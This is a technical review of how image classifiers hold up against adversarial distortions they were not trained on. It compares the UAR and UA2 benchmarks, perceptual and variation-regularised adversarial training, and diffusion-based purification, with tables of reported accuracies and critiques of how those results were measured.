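Random settings mostly cancel out, as random pixel noise does, and the harmful combinations are too rare to find by chance. When Kaufmann and colleagues ran 1,000 random trials per image, accuracy stayed at 74.1%, compared with 7.2% for the gradient search. The harmful settings are also fairly specific to one model. A small vision transformer averaged 69.2% accuracy against random versions of eight distortions, 60.0% against versions optimised on a ResNet-50, and 6.5% against versions optimised on the transformer itself.

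Bad-weather tests are an unreliable proxy for security because models can rank in opposite orders on random and optimised distortions. Against random versions of the eight distortions, the ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% accuracy, better than the same network trained on l2 attacks (43.2%) or l-infinity attacks (40.6%). Against the optimised versions, the ordinary network fell to 1.6%, while the l2-trained and l-infinity-trained networks kept 13.9% and 10.0%. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found that the best vision models now match or beat the best human observers on a new set of random distortions, which is real progress but weak evidence of robustness to optimised ones.

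### The 2019 score and its normalisation

Distortions have no common unit, so a snow budget of 4 can't be compared with a warping budget of 4. Raw accuracies would therefore mostly reflect how strong the experimenters made each attack. To account for this, Kang and colleagues compare every model with networks trained directly on the attack being tested.

For an attack A at size ε, they first find the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε). This is the highest accuracy that a fixed architecture reaches against the attack after training on the same kind of attack, at whatever training size works best. The score for a model M, called Unforeseen Attack Robustness or UAR, adds up accuracies over six sizes:

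UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

A UAR score near 100 means the model does about as well as one whose developer knew the attack in advance, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019). The mean score, mUAR, averages UAR over six attacks that the benchmark keeps for testing: l1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor.

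The range of attack sizes matters because a narrow range can reverse the result. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests, a network trained on l2 attacks seemed to resist Elastic well at small sizes, but larger sizes showed that little robustness had carried over. Their range starts at about the size where, with direct training, accuracy under attack is still close to an ordinary network's accuracy on ordinary images. It ends where even direct training leaves accuracy below 25%, or where people can no longer recognise the images. Within this range, they choose the six sizes whose ATA values are closest to those for l-infinity.

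UAR resembles the transfer share, but it doesn't subtract an undefended model's score, so a model with no adversarial training gets 14.0 on average instead of zero. It also gives mild attacks a lot of weight. For l-infinity, the ATA values at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 (on the 0-to-255 scale) are 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1 and 12.9. A model that matched them at the first four budgets and then failed on every image at 16 and 32 would still get a UAR of 85.

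### More l-infinity training, less robustness elsewhere

Kang and colleagues adversarially trained 48 ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-100 and tested them against eight attacks, the six above plus l-infinity and l2. Training attacks took 10 steps, or 30 for Elastic, and test attacks took 200. Each attack targeted one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, so the accuracies are higher than they would be under untargeted attacks.

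The table gives some of the results. Budgets are on the 0-to-255 scale, and the second column is accuracy on ordinary images.

| Training | No attack | l-infinity UAR | l2 UAR | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| l-infinity, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
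| l2, 1200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| l2, 2400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| l2, 4800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |
| l-infinity, 16, and l2, 4800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Increasing the l-infinity training budget from 4 to 16 raised the l-infinity score from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the mean score on unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. A developer who tested only against l-infinity attacks would have judged the network trained at 16 to be more robust. Kang and colleagues conclude that training at large budgets fits networks closely to l-infinity distortions and worsens their performance on everything else.

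Part of the drop in mUAR must come from lower accuracy on ordinary images, which fell from 83.9% to 74.5% between those two budgets. That is a relative loss of 11%, the same as in mUAR. The score includes mild distortions, on which accuracy can hardly exceed accuracy on ordinary images, so a drop in ordinary accuracy lowers the score too. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes the same effect within a single norm, where stronger training lowers ordinary accuracy and robustness at small budgets.

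But lost accuracy can't fully explain the lower mUAR. At a budget of 32, ordinary accuracy is 16% lower than at 4, whereas mUAR is 25% lower and the l2 score 43% lower. And l2 training with a budget of 2400 reduces ordinary accuracy nearly as much as l-infinity training at 16, yet its mUAR is 13 points higher. So there does seem to be a harmful specialisation, mainly at l-infinity budgets above the usual 8.

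The best result from l2 training, 50.7, is much better than the undefended 14.0. Measured from the undefended score, it provides roughly 43% of the protection that training directly on the attacks would have given, compared with about 33% for the best l-infinity result. Kang and colleagues report large gains against every attack except Fog, though for several attacks another network in their collection scored above 90.

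Adding l-infinity attacks to l2 training doubled the compute and raised mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9. Other combinations did worse. Networks trained on Elastic alone scored 68, 81 and 91 against Elastic as the size of the training attack rose, while networks also trained on l-infinity attacks scored 63, 65 and 43. All these combinations used the worst-case strategy of Tramèr and Boneh. The conflict they found between norms evidently extends to warping, at least with this training method and a ResNet-50.

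### The 2023 redesign

Kaufmann and colleagues replaced most of the attacks and moved to the full ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. Their code contains nineteen differentiable distortions, eighteen of them new by their count, and the benchmark uses eight. JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor remain from 2019, in revised form. The other four are:

- Wood, which overlays rings like those in a plank, drawn with sine waves whose inputs the attack controls;
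- Glitch, which greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar;
- Kaleidoscope, which lays coloured polygons over the image and optimises their colours and the brightness of their edges;
- Pixel, which divides the image into blocks and controls how strongly each one blurs into its average colour.

Developers may not train on the eight test attacks, but they may use the other eleven to tune their defences. They must also let the attacker compute gradients.

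The new score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2), is the plain average of robust accuracy over the eight attacks at a medium distortion size. Unlike mUAR, it doesn't include a comparison with direct training. This makes UA2 easier to compute and understand, but a UA2 of 14 could mean either that the model learned little or that no model could have done much better. UA2 and mUAR scores can't be compared with each other.

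People do far better than any model. Paid raters correctly labelled 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of distorted ones, with Glitch the hardest distortion at 80.2%. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because the raters chose from a short list of answers, while the models chose from 1,000 classes. Still, the raters' accuracy shows that the distortions leave the content of most images intact.

The next table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The l-infinity row, a PGD test with a budget of 4/255, does not count towards UA2. For adversarially trained networks, the column heading gives the training attack and its budget.

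| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, l-infinity 8/255 | ResNet-50, l2 5 | ConvNeXt-base, l-infinity 4/255 | ViT-base, l-infinity 4/255 | ConvNeXt-V2-large | DINOv2 ViT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 76.1 | 76.8 | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| l-infinity | 0.0 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 58.0 | 57.1 | 0.0 | 15.3 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 39.0 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 23.8 | 26.3 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
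| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 47.9 | 47.2 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 17.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 16.1 | 46.2 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 15.5 | 17.2 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 30.2 | 27.1 | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 12.8 | 19.5 | 23.1 | 29.9 |
| UA2 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 22.3 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 27.7 |

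ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, ViT is a vision transformer, and DINOv2 is a family of transformers that Meta pretrained on a very large set of unlabeled images. The last two models in the table had no adversarial training.

### What the averages hide

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend l2 training as the stronger baseline because a ResNet-50 trained that way averages 13.9% across the eight attacks, compared with 10.0% for l-infinity training. That lead comes from the JPEG attack, on which the l2-trained network scores 39.7% and the l-infinity-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4% respectively. The 2019 result in favour of l2 used different attacks, so this doesn't affect it, but the 2023 figures support it less than the overall averages suggest.

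JPEG also seems the least unforeseen of the attacks, although Kang and colleagues call its distortions conspicuously different from norm-bounded ones, and they may look that way to the eye. In both versions of the benchmark, networks without adversarial training fail on it almost completely, however modern they are, just as they do on l-infinity attacks (DINOv2 is an exception discussed below). Networks trained against norm-bounded attacks recover a good part of their accuracy. The likely reason is that a small change to many frequency coefficients becomes a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, which is close to what PGD produces.

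Kaleidoscope is at the other extreme. Both adversarially trained ResNet-50s stay below 1% accuracy, and the much better ConvNeXt-base reaches only 2.5%. Most of the difficulty comes from the polygons rather than from optimising them, because even random polygons reduced an ordinary ResNet-50 to 6.3%. Training on faint pixel noise will not teach a network to recognise partly covered objects. A small ConvNeXt-V2 without adversarial training kept 60.7% against the random polygons, so modern training and architecture evidently help a network cope with the covering.

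The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base and the undefended ConvNeXt-V2-large have similar UA2 but resist different attacks. The ConvNeXt-base is more accurate on JPEG, Wood and Snow, and less accurate on the other five attacks. Union accuracy over the eight attacks is at most 2.5% for the ConvNeXt-base and 8.1% for the ViT-base, and zero for the ConvNeXt-V2-large.

Training on one of these distortions doesn't help much against the others either. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) includes networks trained on a single attack from the redesigned benchmark. Without the paper's added regularisation, a network trained on Wood scored 93.0% against Wood and 28.0% against Glitch, while one trained on Glitch scored 90.8% against Glitch and 32.0% against Wood. The transfer share is therefore at most 31% from Wood to Glitch and 34% from Glitch to Wood,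 and lower if an undefended network scores above zero. Each of the two networks scored 0% against at least one of the twelve attacks in the test.

### DINOv2 and the limits of PGD

DINOv2 ViT-large has the highest score in the table, although it was trained without adversarial examples. The paper's figures for it are inconsistent. A summary table gives 27.7% against l-infinity attacks and a UA2 of 27.2, while the detailed table gives 15.3% and 27.7. The summary table is probably wrong, because the eight individual scores average 27.7 and a separate test also gives 15.3%.

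A more serious problem is that DINOv2's 15.3% accuracy against l-infinity attacks is too high. When Kaufmann and colleagues raised the PGD budget from 2/255 to 8/255, DINOv2's accuracy fell only from 16.7% to 14.4%, while that of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 halved. Quadrupling the budget should do much more damage, so the small drop suggests that PGD was getting stuck. Two of the stronger attacks in AutoAttack reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 0.0% at every budget. At 4/255, they lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

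Later work supports the lower figure. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports scores between 0.5% and 1.8% under AutoAttack for undefended DINOv2 models of three sizes. Pretraining without labels also doesn't generally seem to give this kind of robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), seven models pretrained this way and one trained with labels all scored 1.5% or less under one of the stronger PGD settings.

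All eight ImageNet-UA attacks rely on PGD. If PGD gets stuck on DINOv2 when it searches over pixels, it may also get stuck when it searches over the hidden parameters of distortions such as snow, and DINOv2's score of 27.7 could be much lower with a better search. None of these papers applied AutoAttack's methods to the hidden parameters, so how much, if at all, the score overstates DINOv2's robustness is unknown. The adversarially trained ViT-base, at 25.8, is the safer candidate for the most robust model in the table.

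*Robustness Tokens* also gives a little evidence on model size. The method trains a few extra input tokens against PGD and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Under AutoAttack, which differs from the training attack only in its search method, the small, base and large DINOv2 models scored 29.5%, 46.4% and 60.1%. The larger models are clearly more robust to the new search, but we can't tell from these scores alone whether they also keep a larger share of what they gained against PGD.

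### Has general progress in vision helped?

Kaufmann and colleagues argue that almost a decade of progress in computer vision has partly carried over to unforeseen attacks, even without adversarial training. They cite the improvement from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-V2-huge, whose eight scores average 17.7 (their text gives 19.1). Unlike DINOv2, the ConvNeXt-V2 models score 0.0% against ordinary l-infinity PGD, so there is no comparable sign that the attack's search got stuck. The claim seems right for these attacks, except JPEG, but it is harder to say which part of the progress caused the improvement.

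Larger models have higher UA2 scores, up to a point. ConvNeXt-V2 models with 28.6, 89 and 198 million parameters score 9.8, 14.9 and 19.1, but the huge version, with about 660 million, scores 17.7. In the older ConvNeXt-V1 series, the gains level off sooner, with scores of 5.1, 9.7 and 10.6 at nearly the same sizes as the three smaller V2 models.

V2 added pretraining without labels and a new normalisation layer to V1. It scored 4.7 points higher than V1 at the smallest size and 8.5 points higher at the largest. The V2 model with 28.6 million parameters matches the V1 model with 89 million. Because V2 introduced both changes together, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

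Kang and colleagues had found almost no effect of model size in 2019. With only ordinary training on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 scored 12.0 on their scale, a ResNet-50 scored 13.2, and a ResNeXt-101, which has more than three times the parameters of the ResNet-50, scored 13.4. Pretraining the ResNeXt-101 on roughly a billion images, about a thousand times as much data, raised its score modestly, to 19.0.

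Extra data made even less difference to ConvNeXt-V2-large's resistance to optimised distortions, though it improved accuracy on ordinary images. The version in the table above, which was also trained on ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection with about 22,000 classes, scores 19.2. The 198-million-parameter model in the size comparison scores 19.1. It was probably trained without ImageNet-22K, because its accuracy on ordinary images is lower (85.8% versus 87.3%).

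Data seem to matter much more when the training is adversarial. On a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues tested WideResNet-28-10 networks trained on l-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255. One trained on the standard images had a UA2 of 37.3, and one trained on about a thousand times as many images from a generative model had a UA2 of 51.5. The training code also differed, but the 14-point gap is larger than most of the others here.

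How much data augmentation, which randomly alters training images to add variety, helps depends on the test. AugMix, which blends several simple alterations, raised the 2019 score of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2, the best result without adversarial training. In the redesigned test, it raised the same architecture's score only from 1.6 to 3.5, less than CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another and reached 6.1. The most likely reason is that the 2019 score includes very mild distortions, for which a small gain in robustness can raise the score a lot.

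Augmentation works better as an addition to adversarial training than as a substitute. PixMix, which mixes training images with fractals and other complex patterns, had a UA2 of only 15.0 by itself on CIFAR-10. Adding it to l-infinity training raised UA2 from 37.3 to 45.1 at a budget of 4/255 and from 41.4 to 47.4 at 8/255, and also improved ordinary accuracy. Training on several norms helped too. Meta Noise Generation, which learns what noise to train on, reached 51.1, compared with 39.8 for l-infinity training in the same comparison. This seems to conflict with the 2019 finding that a second norm adds nothing, although the dataset, the network and the way of combining attacks all differ. Perceptual training and variation regularisation, both designed for unknown attacks, brought smaller gains on ImageNet-100.

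None of this isolates the effect of size on adversarially trained networks. The nearest comparison is between three networks trained on l-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255. The ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 7.9, the ConvNeXt-base 22.3 and the ViT-base 25.8. The ConvNeXt-base and ViT-base have nearly the same number of parameters, between three and four times as many as the ResNet-50.

Part of the ConvNeXt's lead predates adversarial training. The undefended ConvNeXt-V1 of the same size scores 9.7, while the undefended ResNet-50 scores 1.6. Adversarial training added about 12.6 points to the ConvNeXt and 6.3 to the ResNet. The larger network thus gained twice as much against attacks that neither had seen, but it also had a newer architecture and probably a better training recipe, so size may explain only part of the difference.

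## Image defences designed for unknown attacks

Training on several norms, or on a list of distortions, still requires the developer to choose the attacks in advance. One way researchers have tried to avoid this is to train on a perturbation set broad enough to include most changes that people would not notice. Another is to penalise large changes in the network's internal features under the training attack, in the hope that the features will also change little under other attacks. A third is to clean each image before classifying it, without changing the classifier.

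### Training on a perceptual distance

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to train on every change too small for a person to notice. Nobody can compute that set, so they approximated it with LPIPS, a distance that Zhang and colleagues had proposed in 2018. LPIPS measures how differently a neural network responds to two images:

1. Run both images through a convolutional network and record the activations of every layer. At each position in a layer, the activations form a vector.
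2. Scale each vector to length 1, then divide it by the square root of the number of positions in its layer, so that large layers do not dominate.
3. Join all the vectors for image x into one long vector, φ(x). The LPIPS distance between x and x′ is the Euclidean length of φ(x) − φ(x′).

If a network with five layers spread the change evenly, a distance of 0.5 would turn each activation vector by about 13 degrees.

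Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS against human perception by showing online workers an original image and an altered one in quick succession and asking whether the two differed. Across seven attacks at three strengths each, LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the change.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) keeps the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues but limits the LPIPS distance instead of a norm. This limit is hard to enforce exactly, so the training attack searches for the altered image that maximises

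loss − λ × max(0, LPIPS distance − ε)

The penalty is zero when the distance is within the budget ε and grows in proportion to any excess. The network then trains on the altered images as usual. The distance can be computed with a separate, fixed AlexNet or with the network being trained. In the second case, the perturbation set changes as the weights change.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100. The attack budgets are set so that people notice each attack about equally often. LPA is a stronger version of PAT's training attack, and the union column covers the five attacks to its left.

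| Training | No attack | l-infinity | l2 | JPEG | StAdv | Recolouring | LPA | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| l2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| PAT, own distance | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 2.4 | 32.5 |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 1.6 | 25.5 |

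PAT more than doubles the best single-norm union accuracy without training on any of the five attacks. Compared with l2 training, it improves only on StAdv and recolouring, and scores about the same or slightly lower on the other three attacks. When PAT uses its own distance, its transfer share ranges from 64% for recolouring (after subtracting the 2.4% that an undefended network scores) to 92% for l2, a much more even spread than for either norm.

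On CIFAR-10, PAT with its own distance reached 21.9% union accuracy against four attacks. A network trained on all four with the worst-case strategy reached 21.4% and took about four times as long to train. On the same dataset, PAT improves mean accuracy on unseen attacks by less than the near doubling that Laidlaw and colleagues report. Their means for single-norm networks appear to include LPA, on which those networks score about zero, whereas their means for PAT do not. Without LPA, the mean for the l2-trained network rises from 25.3% to 33.6%, compared with 45.6% for PAT with its own distance.

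### How new the test attacks are to PAT

Dai and colleagues object that the LPIPS attack is the strongest one in these tests and already contains a large portion of the others. By their stricter definition, the attacks it contains do not count as unforeseen.

Laidlaw and colleagues' own results partly support the objection. They found that nearly all images vulnerable to l2 or StAdv attacks were also vulnerable to LPA. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because LPA fools these networks on almost every image, so it would overlap with any other attack. Their distance measurements are stronger evidence. The l2 sizes of the five kinds of attack vary widely, but their LPIPS distances are similar, so a single moderate LPIPS budget can cover most of them.

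PAT was designed for broad coverage, so the objection does not make it less useful. But it does mean the results mainly show that training on a large set of perturbations helps against weaker attacks within that set. Even this is not guaranteed, since the PAT networks fail on more than 97% of ImageNet-100 images under LPA.

PAT is also limited by the weaknesses of LPIPS, the network it uses to measure distance. *R-LPIPS* (2023) replaced LPIPS with a version trained to resist adversarial changes and found that a PAT network was highly vulnerable to attacks bounded by the new distance. Perceptual training also brought only modest gains on the redesigned ImageNet-UA distortions, which LPIPS may cover less well.

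### Replacing the perceptual distance with a simple penalty

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, argue that PAT works mainly because its attack uses a penalty, and that the perceptual distance matters less. Their training attack has no fixed budget. It takes five gradient steps to maximise

loss − λ × (l2 length of the change)

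and follows the same schedule for λ on every image. The size of the change then depends on the image. Images that the network classifies correctly and confidently receive large changes, while those it already gets wrong receive almost none.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tuned most of the methods to an ordinary accuracy of about 80%. Mean accuracy over seven unseen attacks was 55.4% for the penalty method, 49.4% for PAT and 47.7% for l2 training. Two of the seven, random noise and blur, were not optimised against the network. Over the other five, the means were 54.5%, 50.2% and 44.7%, which narrows the penalty method's lead over PAT. PAT was still better on StAdv, at 45.3% versus 41.6%. On ImageNet-100, with a ResNet-34, the penalty method averaged 40.5% and PAT 37.4%.

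Part of the gain seems to come from giving each image its own perturbation budget. When Azizmalayeri and Rohban kept ordinary PGD but gave smaller budgets to images on which the network was less confident, mean accuracy against unseen attacks rose from 40.8% to 44.5% for l-infinity training, but only from 47.7% to 48.6% for l2.

They also offer a theoretical reason. At the optimum, λ equals the rate at which the worst-case loss rises as the l2 budget grows, so if λ is low, an attack somewhat larger than those in training should do little extra damage. The measured rate was lowest for their own network, at 0.38. But it was higher for PAT (0.76) than for l-infinity training (0.63), even though PAT did better on unseen attacks, so the rate can explain only part of the difference.

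### A bound based on feature variation

Dai and colleagues treat the problem more formally, with a source set S of changes for the training attacker and a larger target set T, containing S, for the test attacker. They split the network into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a top classifier g, which turns those numbers into class scores. The variation of h over a set N is the largest distance between the features of any two images in the set, averaged over the data:

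V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

The bound on the extra risk is

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

Here L_S and L_T are the expected worst-case losses under the two attackers. The constant σ limits how fast the class scores can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. The proof uses the fact that the worst image in S and the worst image in T both lie in T. Their features are therefore at most V(h, T) apart on average, and the two constants turn this bound into a bound on the difference in loss.

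Dai and colleagues bound V(h, T), the variation of a feature extractor h over the unknown attack set T, by assuming that an expansion function s exists. This function is increasing, goes to zero as its input does, and satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every h that training could produce, where S is the known attack set. Under this assumption, reducing the variation over S also lowers the bound on the variation over T.

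As a toy example of how the terms fit together, take an image with two pixels, 0.6 and 0.3, the label +1, and a single feature h = 3 × (first pixel) − (second pixel), which equals 1.5. Let the loss be the amount by which h falls short of 1, or zero if h is at least 1, so that ρ and σ are both 1.

The training attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1 and lower h to 1.1, which leaves the loss at zero. The test attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.2 and lower h to 0.7, which gives a loss of 0.3. The variation is the full range of h under each attacker, which is 0.8 in training and 1.6 at test, and the expansion function is s(v) = 2v. The bound allows the loss to rise by up to 1.6, over five times the actual rise of 0.3.

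Halving both weights in h reduces the variation over T to 0.8 and the rise in loss between the two attackers from 0.3 to 0.2. But it also lowers h to 0.75 on the unaltered image, which raises the loss there from 0 to 0.25, and the losses under the two attackers become 0.45 and 0.65. A small gap between training and test attacks is therefore no advantage if the network does worse on unaltered images and under both attacks.

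The assumption most open to doubt is that an expansion function exists. None exists if the source set S contains only the unaltered image, because the variation over S is then always zero and gives no information about the variation over T. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists when h is linear, the ratio of h's largest to smallest stretching factor is bounded, and the attacks are norm-bounded. For neural networks they have only measurements. Across 315 saved versions of ResNet-18, the variation over several larger norm-based sets stayed below a line with a fairly small slope. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose and may predict the loss under an unforeseen attack poorly.

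### Gains and costs of variation regularisation

Variation regularisation implements the idea by adding λ × V(h, S) to the adversarial training loss. For each image, PGD searches jointly for two altered versions whose class scores differ as much as possible. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Training budgets were 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2. Each unseen-attack column counts an image as correct only if the network also classifies it correctly under the training attack, and the union column also includes a recolouring attack.

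| Network and training attack | λ | No attack | Training attack | l-infinity (12/255) | l2 (1) | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, l2 | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 34.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-18, l2 | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 13.4 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-18, l-infinity | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 24.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-18, l-infinity | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 24.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
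| WRN-28-10, l-infinity | 0 | 85.9 | 49.9 | 28.7 | 20.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| WRN-28-10, l-infinity | 0.7 | 72.7 | 49.9 | 35.1 | 22.3 | 25.3 | 14.7 |

The largest gains are against StAdv, an attack for which Dai and colleagues have no theorem about the expansion function. The loss of ordinary accuracy depends on the training norm. The ResNet-18 trained on l2 loses about 3 points of ordinary accuracy and gains 11 points of union accuracy, while the two l-infinity networks lose 10 and 13 points for similar gains. Accuracy against the training attack hardly changes, so a developer who measured only that accuracy and ordinary accuracy would see little reason to use the penalty. Even with the penalty, the networks misclassify more than five in six images under at least one attack.

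The penalty also works with PAT, where it has little effect on ordinary accuracy. With a training budget of 0.5 in LPIPS distance, union accuracy against the original four CIFAR-10 attacks rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, though accuracy fell by about 7 points against each of the two norms. With a budget of 1, union accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%. PAT with AlexNet therefore depends on a large training budget unless something else keeps the features steady. Under LPA, the network with the larger budget improved from 9.8% to 30.8%.

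### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. DiffPure, the defence of Nie and colleagues, uses such a model to clean images for an ordinary classifier:

1. Mix the incoming image with a moderate amount of random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step.
3. Classify the result.

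Neither model is trained on any attack. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, which should mask the perturbation, but too much noise destroys the image's content. At a typical CIFAR-10 setting, the noise on each value is about five times the largest change allowed by an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The best amount differs between attacks and is highest for StAdv, so the defence still relies on some assumptions about the attacker.

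Nie and colleagues used a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and the same attack budgets as the original PAT tests. They reported 88.2% accuracy on ordinary images, 70.0% against l-infinity attacks, 70.9% against l2 and 55.0% against StAdv. All three accuracies under attack were higher than those of networks trained directly on the corresponding attack, which would put the transfer share above 100%. A share that high can be real, but in the multi-norm experiments it indicated a faulty measurement.

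### Stronger tests of purification

A gradient attack on a purifier has to trace each pixel's effect back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this problem with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation numerically. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found that this gradient was too inaccurate for a strong attack. They used a shortened version of the denoising process, for which they could compute gradients directly, and averaged the gradients over 20 random runs at each step of the attack.

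DiffPure's accuracy against l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.4% under an attack using the adjoint gradient to 46.8% under a stronger attack. GDMP, a related purifier, fell from 75.6% under an earlier approximate attack to 24.1%. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture scored 66.0% under the same kind of test. AutoAttack, the usual standard, was weaker here and reduced DiffPure's accuracy only to 63.6%. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure on purifiers to unstable gradients, high memory use and randomness.

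DiffPure's accuracy fell less in the l2 tests. At a budget of 0.5, it was 79.5% under Lee and Kim's attack, compared with 81.7% under AutoAttack. Lee and Kim did not repeat the StAdv test.

Nie and colleagues had also reported that purification improves an adversarially trained classifier. Lee and Kim found the opposite with the better gradients. One such classifier scored 69.0% alone and 58.2% with purification.

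Lee and Kim also proposed an improved purifier that cleans the image eight times, using little noise at first and more later, and combines ten such runs. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.8% to 55.8%, still below adversarial training. On ImageNet it reached 42.2%, slightly above the 39.1% of the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their comparison.

Another problem is that a purifier adds fresh noise each time, so the same altered image may fail to fool the classifier once and succeed on the next try. Wang, Fu and colleagues found in *DiffHammer* that for 46.3% of images, DiffPure sometimes withstood the attack and sometimes did not. Testing each image once overstated robustness by 17.9 percentage points compared with letting the attacker submit it ten times.

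*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) corrected several errors in earlier gradient code and then separated the two effects. DiffPure scored 48.1% with a single try, close to Lee and Kim's figure. When any error in ten tries counted as a failure, DiffPure scored 17.2% and GDMP scored 7.0%.

Whether the ten-try figure is fair depends on the application. It suits a login system, where an attacker needs only one success, but it also counts errors caused by the defence's own randomness rather than by an attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DiffPure classified 91.0% of unattacked images correctly on average but only 76.6% correctly in all ten tries.

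Kassis and colleagues suggest a majority vote over the ten purified copies as a partial remedy, which gives DiffPure a score of 39.5%. That is roughly 60% of what good adversarial training on l-infinity achieves with the same architecture, even though DiffPure was not trained on any attack. By this measure, purification provides useful protection, though far less than the original scores suggested.

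However, voting did not help against an attack by Kassis and colleagues that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels and limits perceptual distance instead of a norm. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to at most 3.1% for DiffPure, even with voting over 128 copies, and to 0.8% for an adversarially trained network.

Researchers are still improving purifiers and the gradients used to test them. *ADBM* (2024) argues that even the 2023 re-evaluations were insufficient and proposes a new purifier. *CLIPure* (2025), which cleans an image's internal representation instead of its pixels, acknowledges that missing gradients in its own tests had hidden the defence's weakness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purification rarely restores the original image and mostly smooths the perturbation into a more uniform response.

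Tests now often check whether the attack has run long enough. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) ran this check on purifiers that protect AI agents reading web pages. On 20 pages, a longer attack lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so at least the second purifier's original score was too high.

### Evidence across model sizes

Very little of this work varies model size. Laidlaw and colleagues used ResNet-50 throughout, and Azizmalayeri and Rohban used one network for each dataset.

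Dai and colleagues report results for a ResNet-18 and a WRN-28-10, which has more than three times as many parameters. Without the penalty, the larger network is about 2 points better against the l-infinity training attack and slightly better at the larger l-infinity budget, but worse against l2 and StAdv. Its union accuracy is 1.1%, compared with 2.5% for the smaller network. With the penalty, the larger network has the higher union accuracy, after gaining 13.6 points compared with the smaller network's 10.1, and their ordinary accuracy is almost equal. This is only a hint that size helps more when training explicitly targets unseen attacks, because the networks also differ in architecture and were trained with different values of λ.

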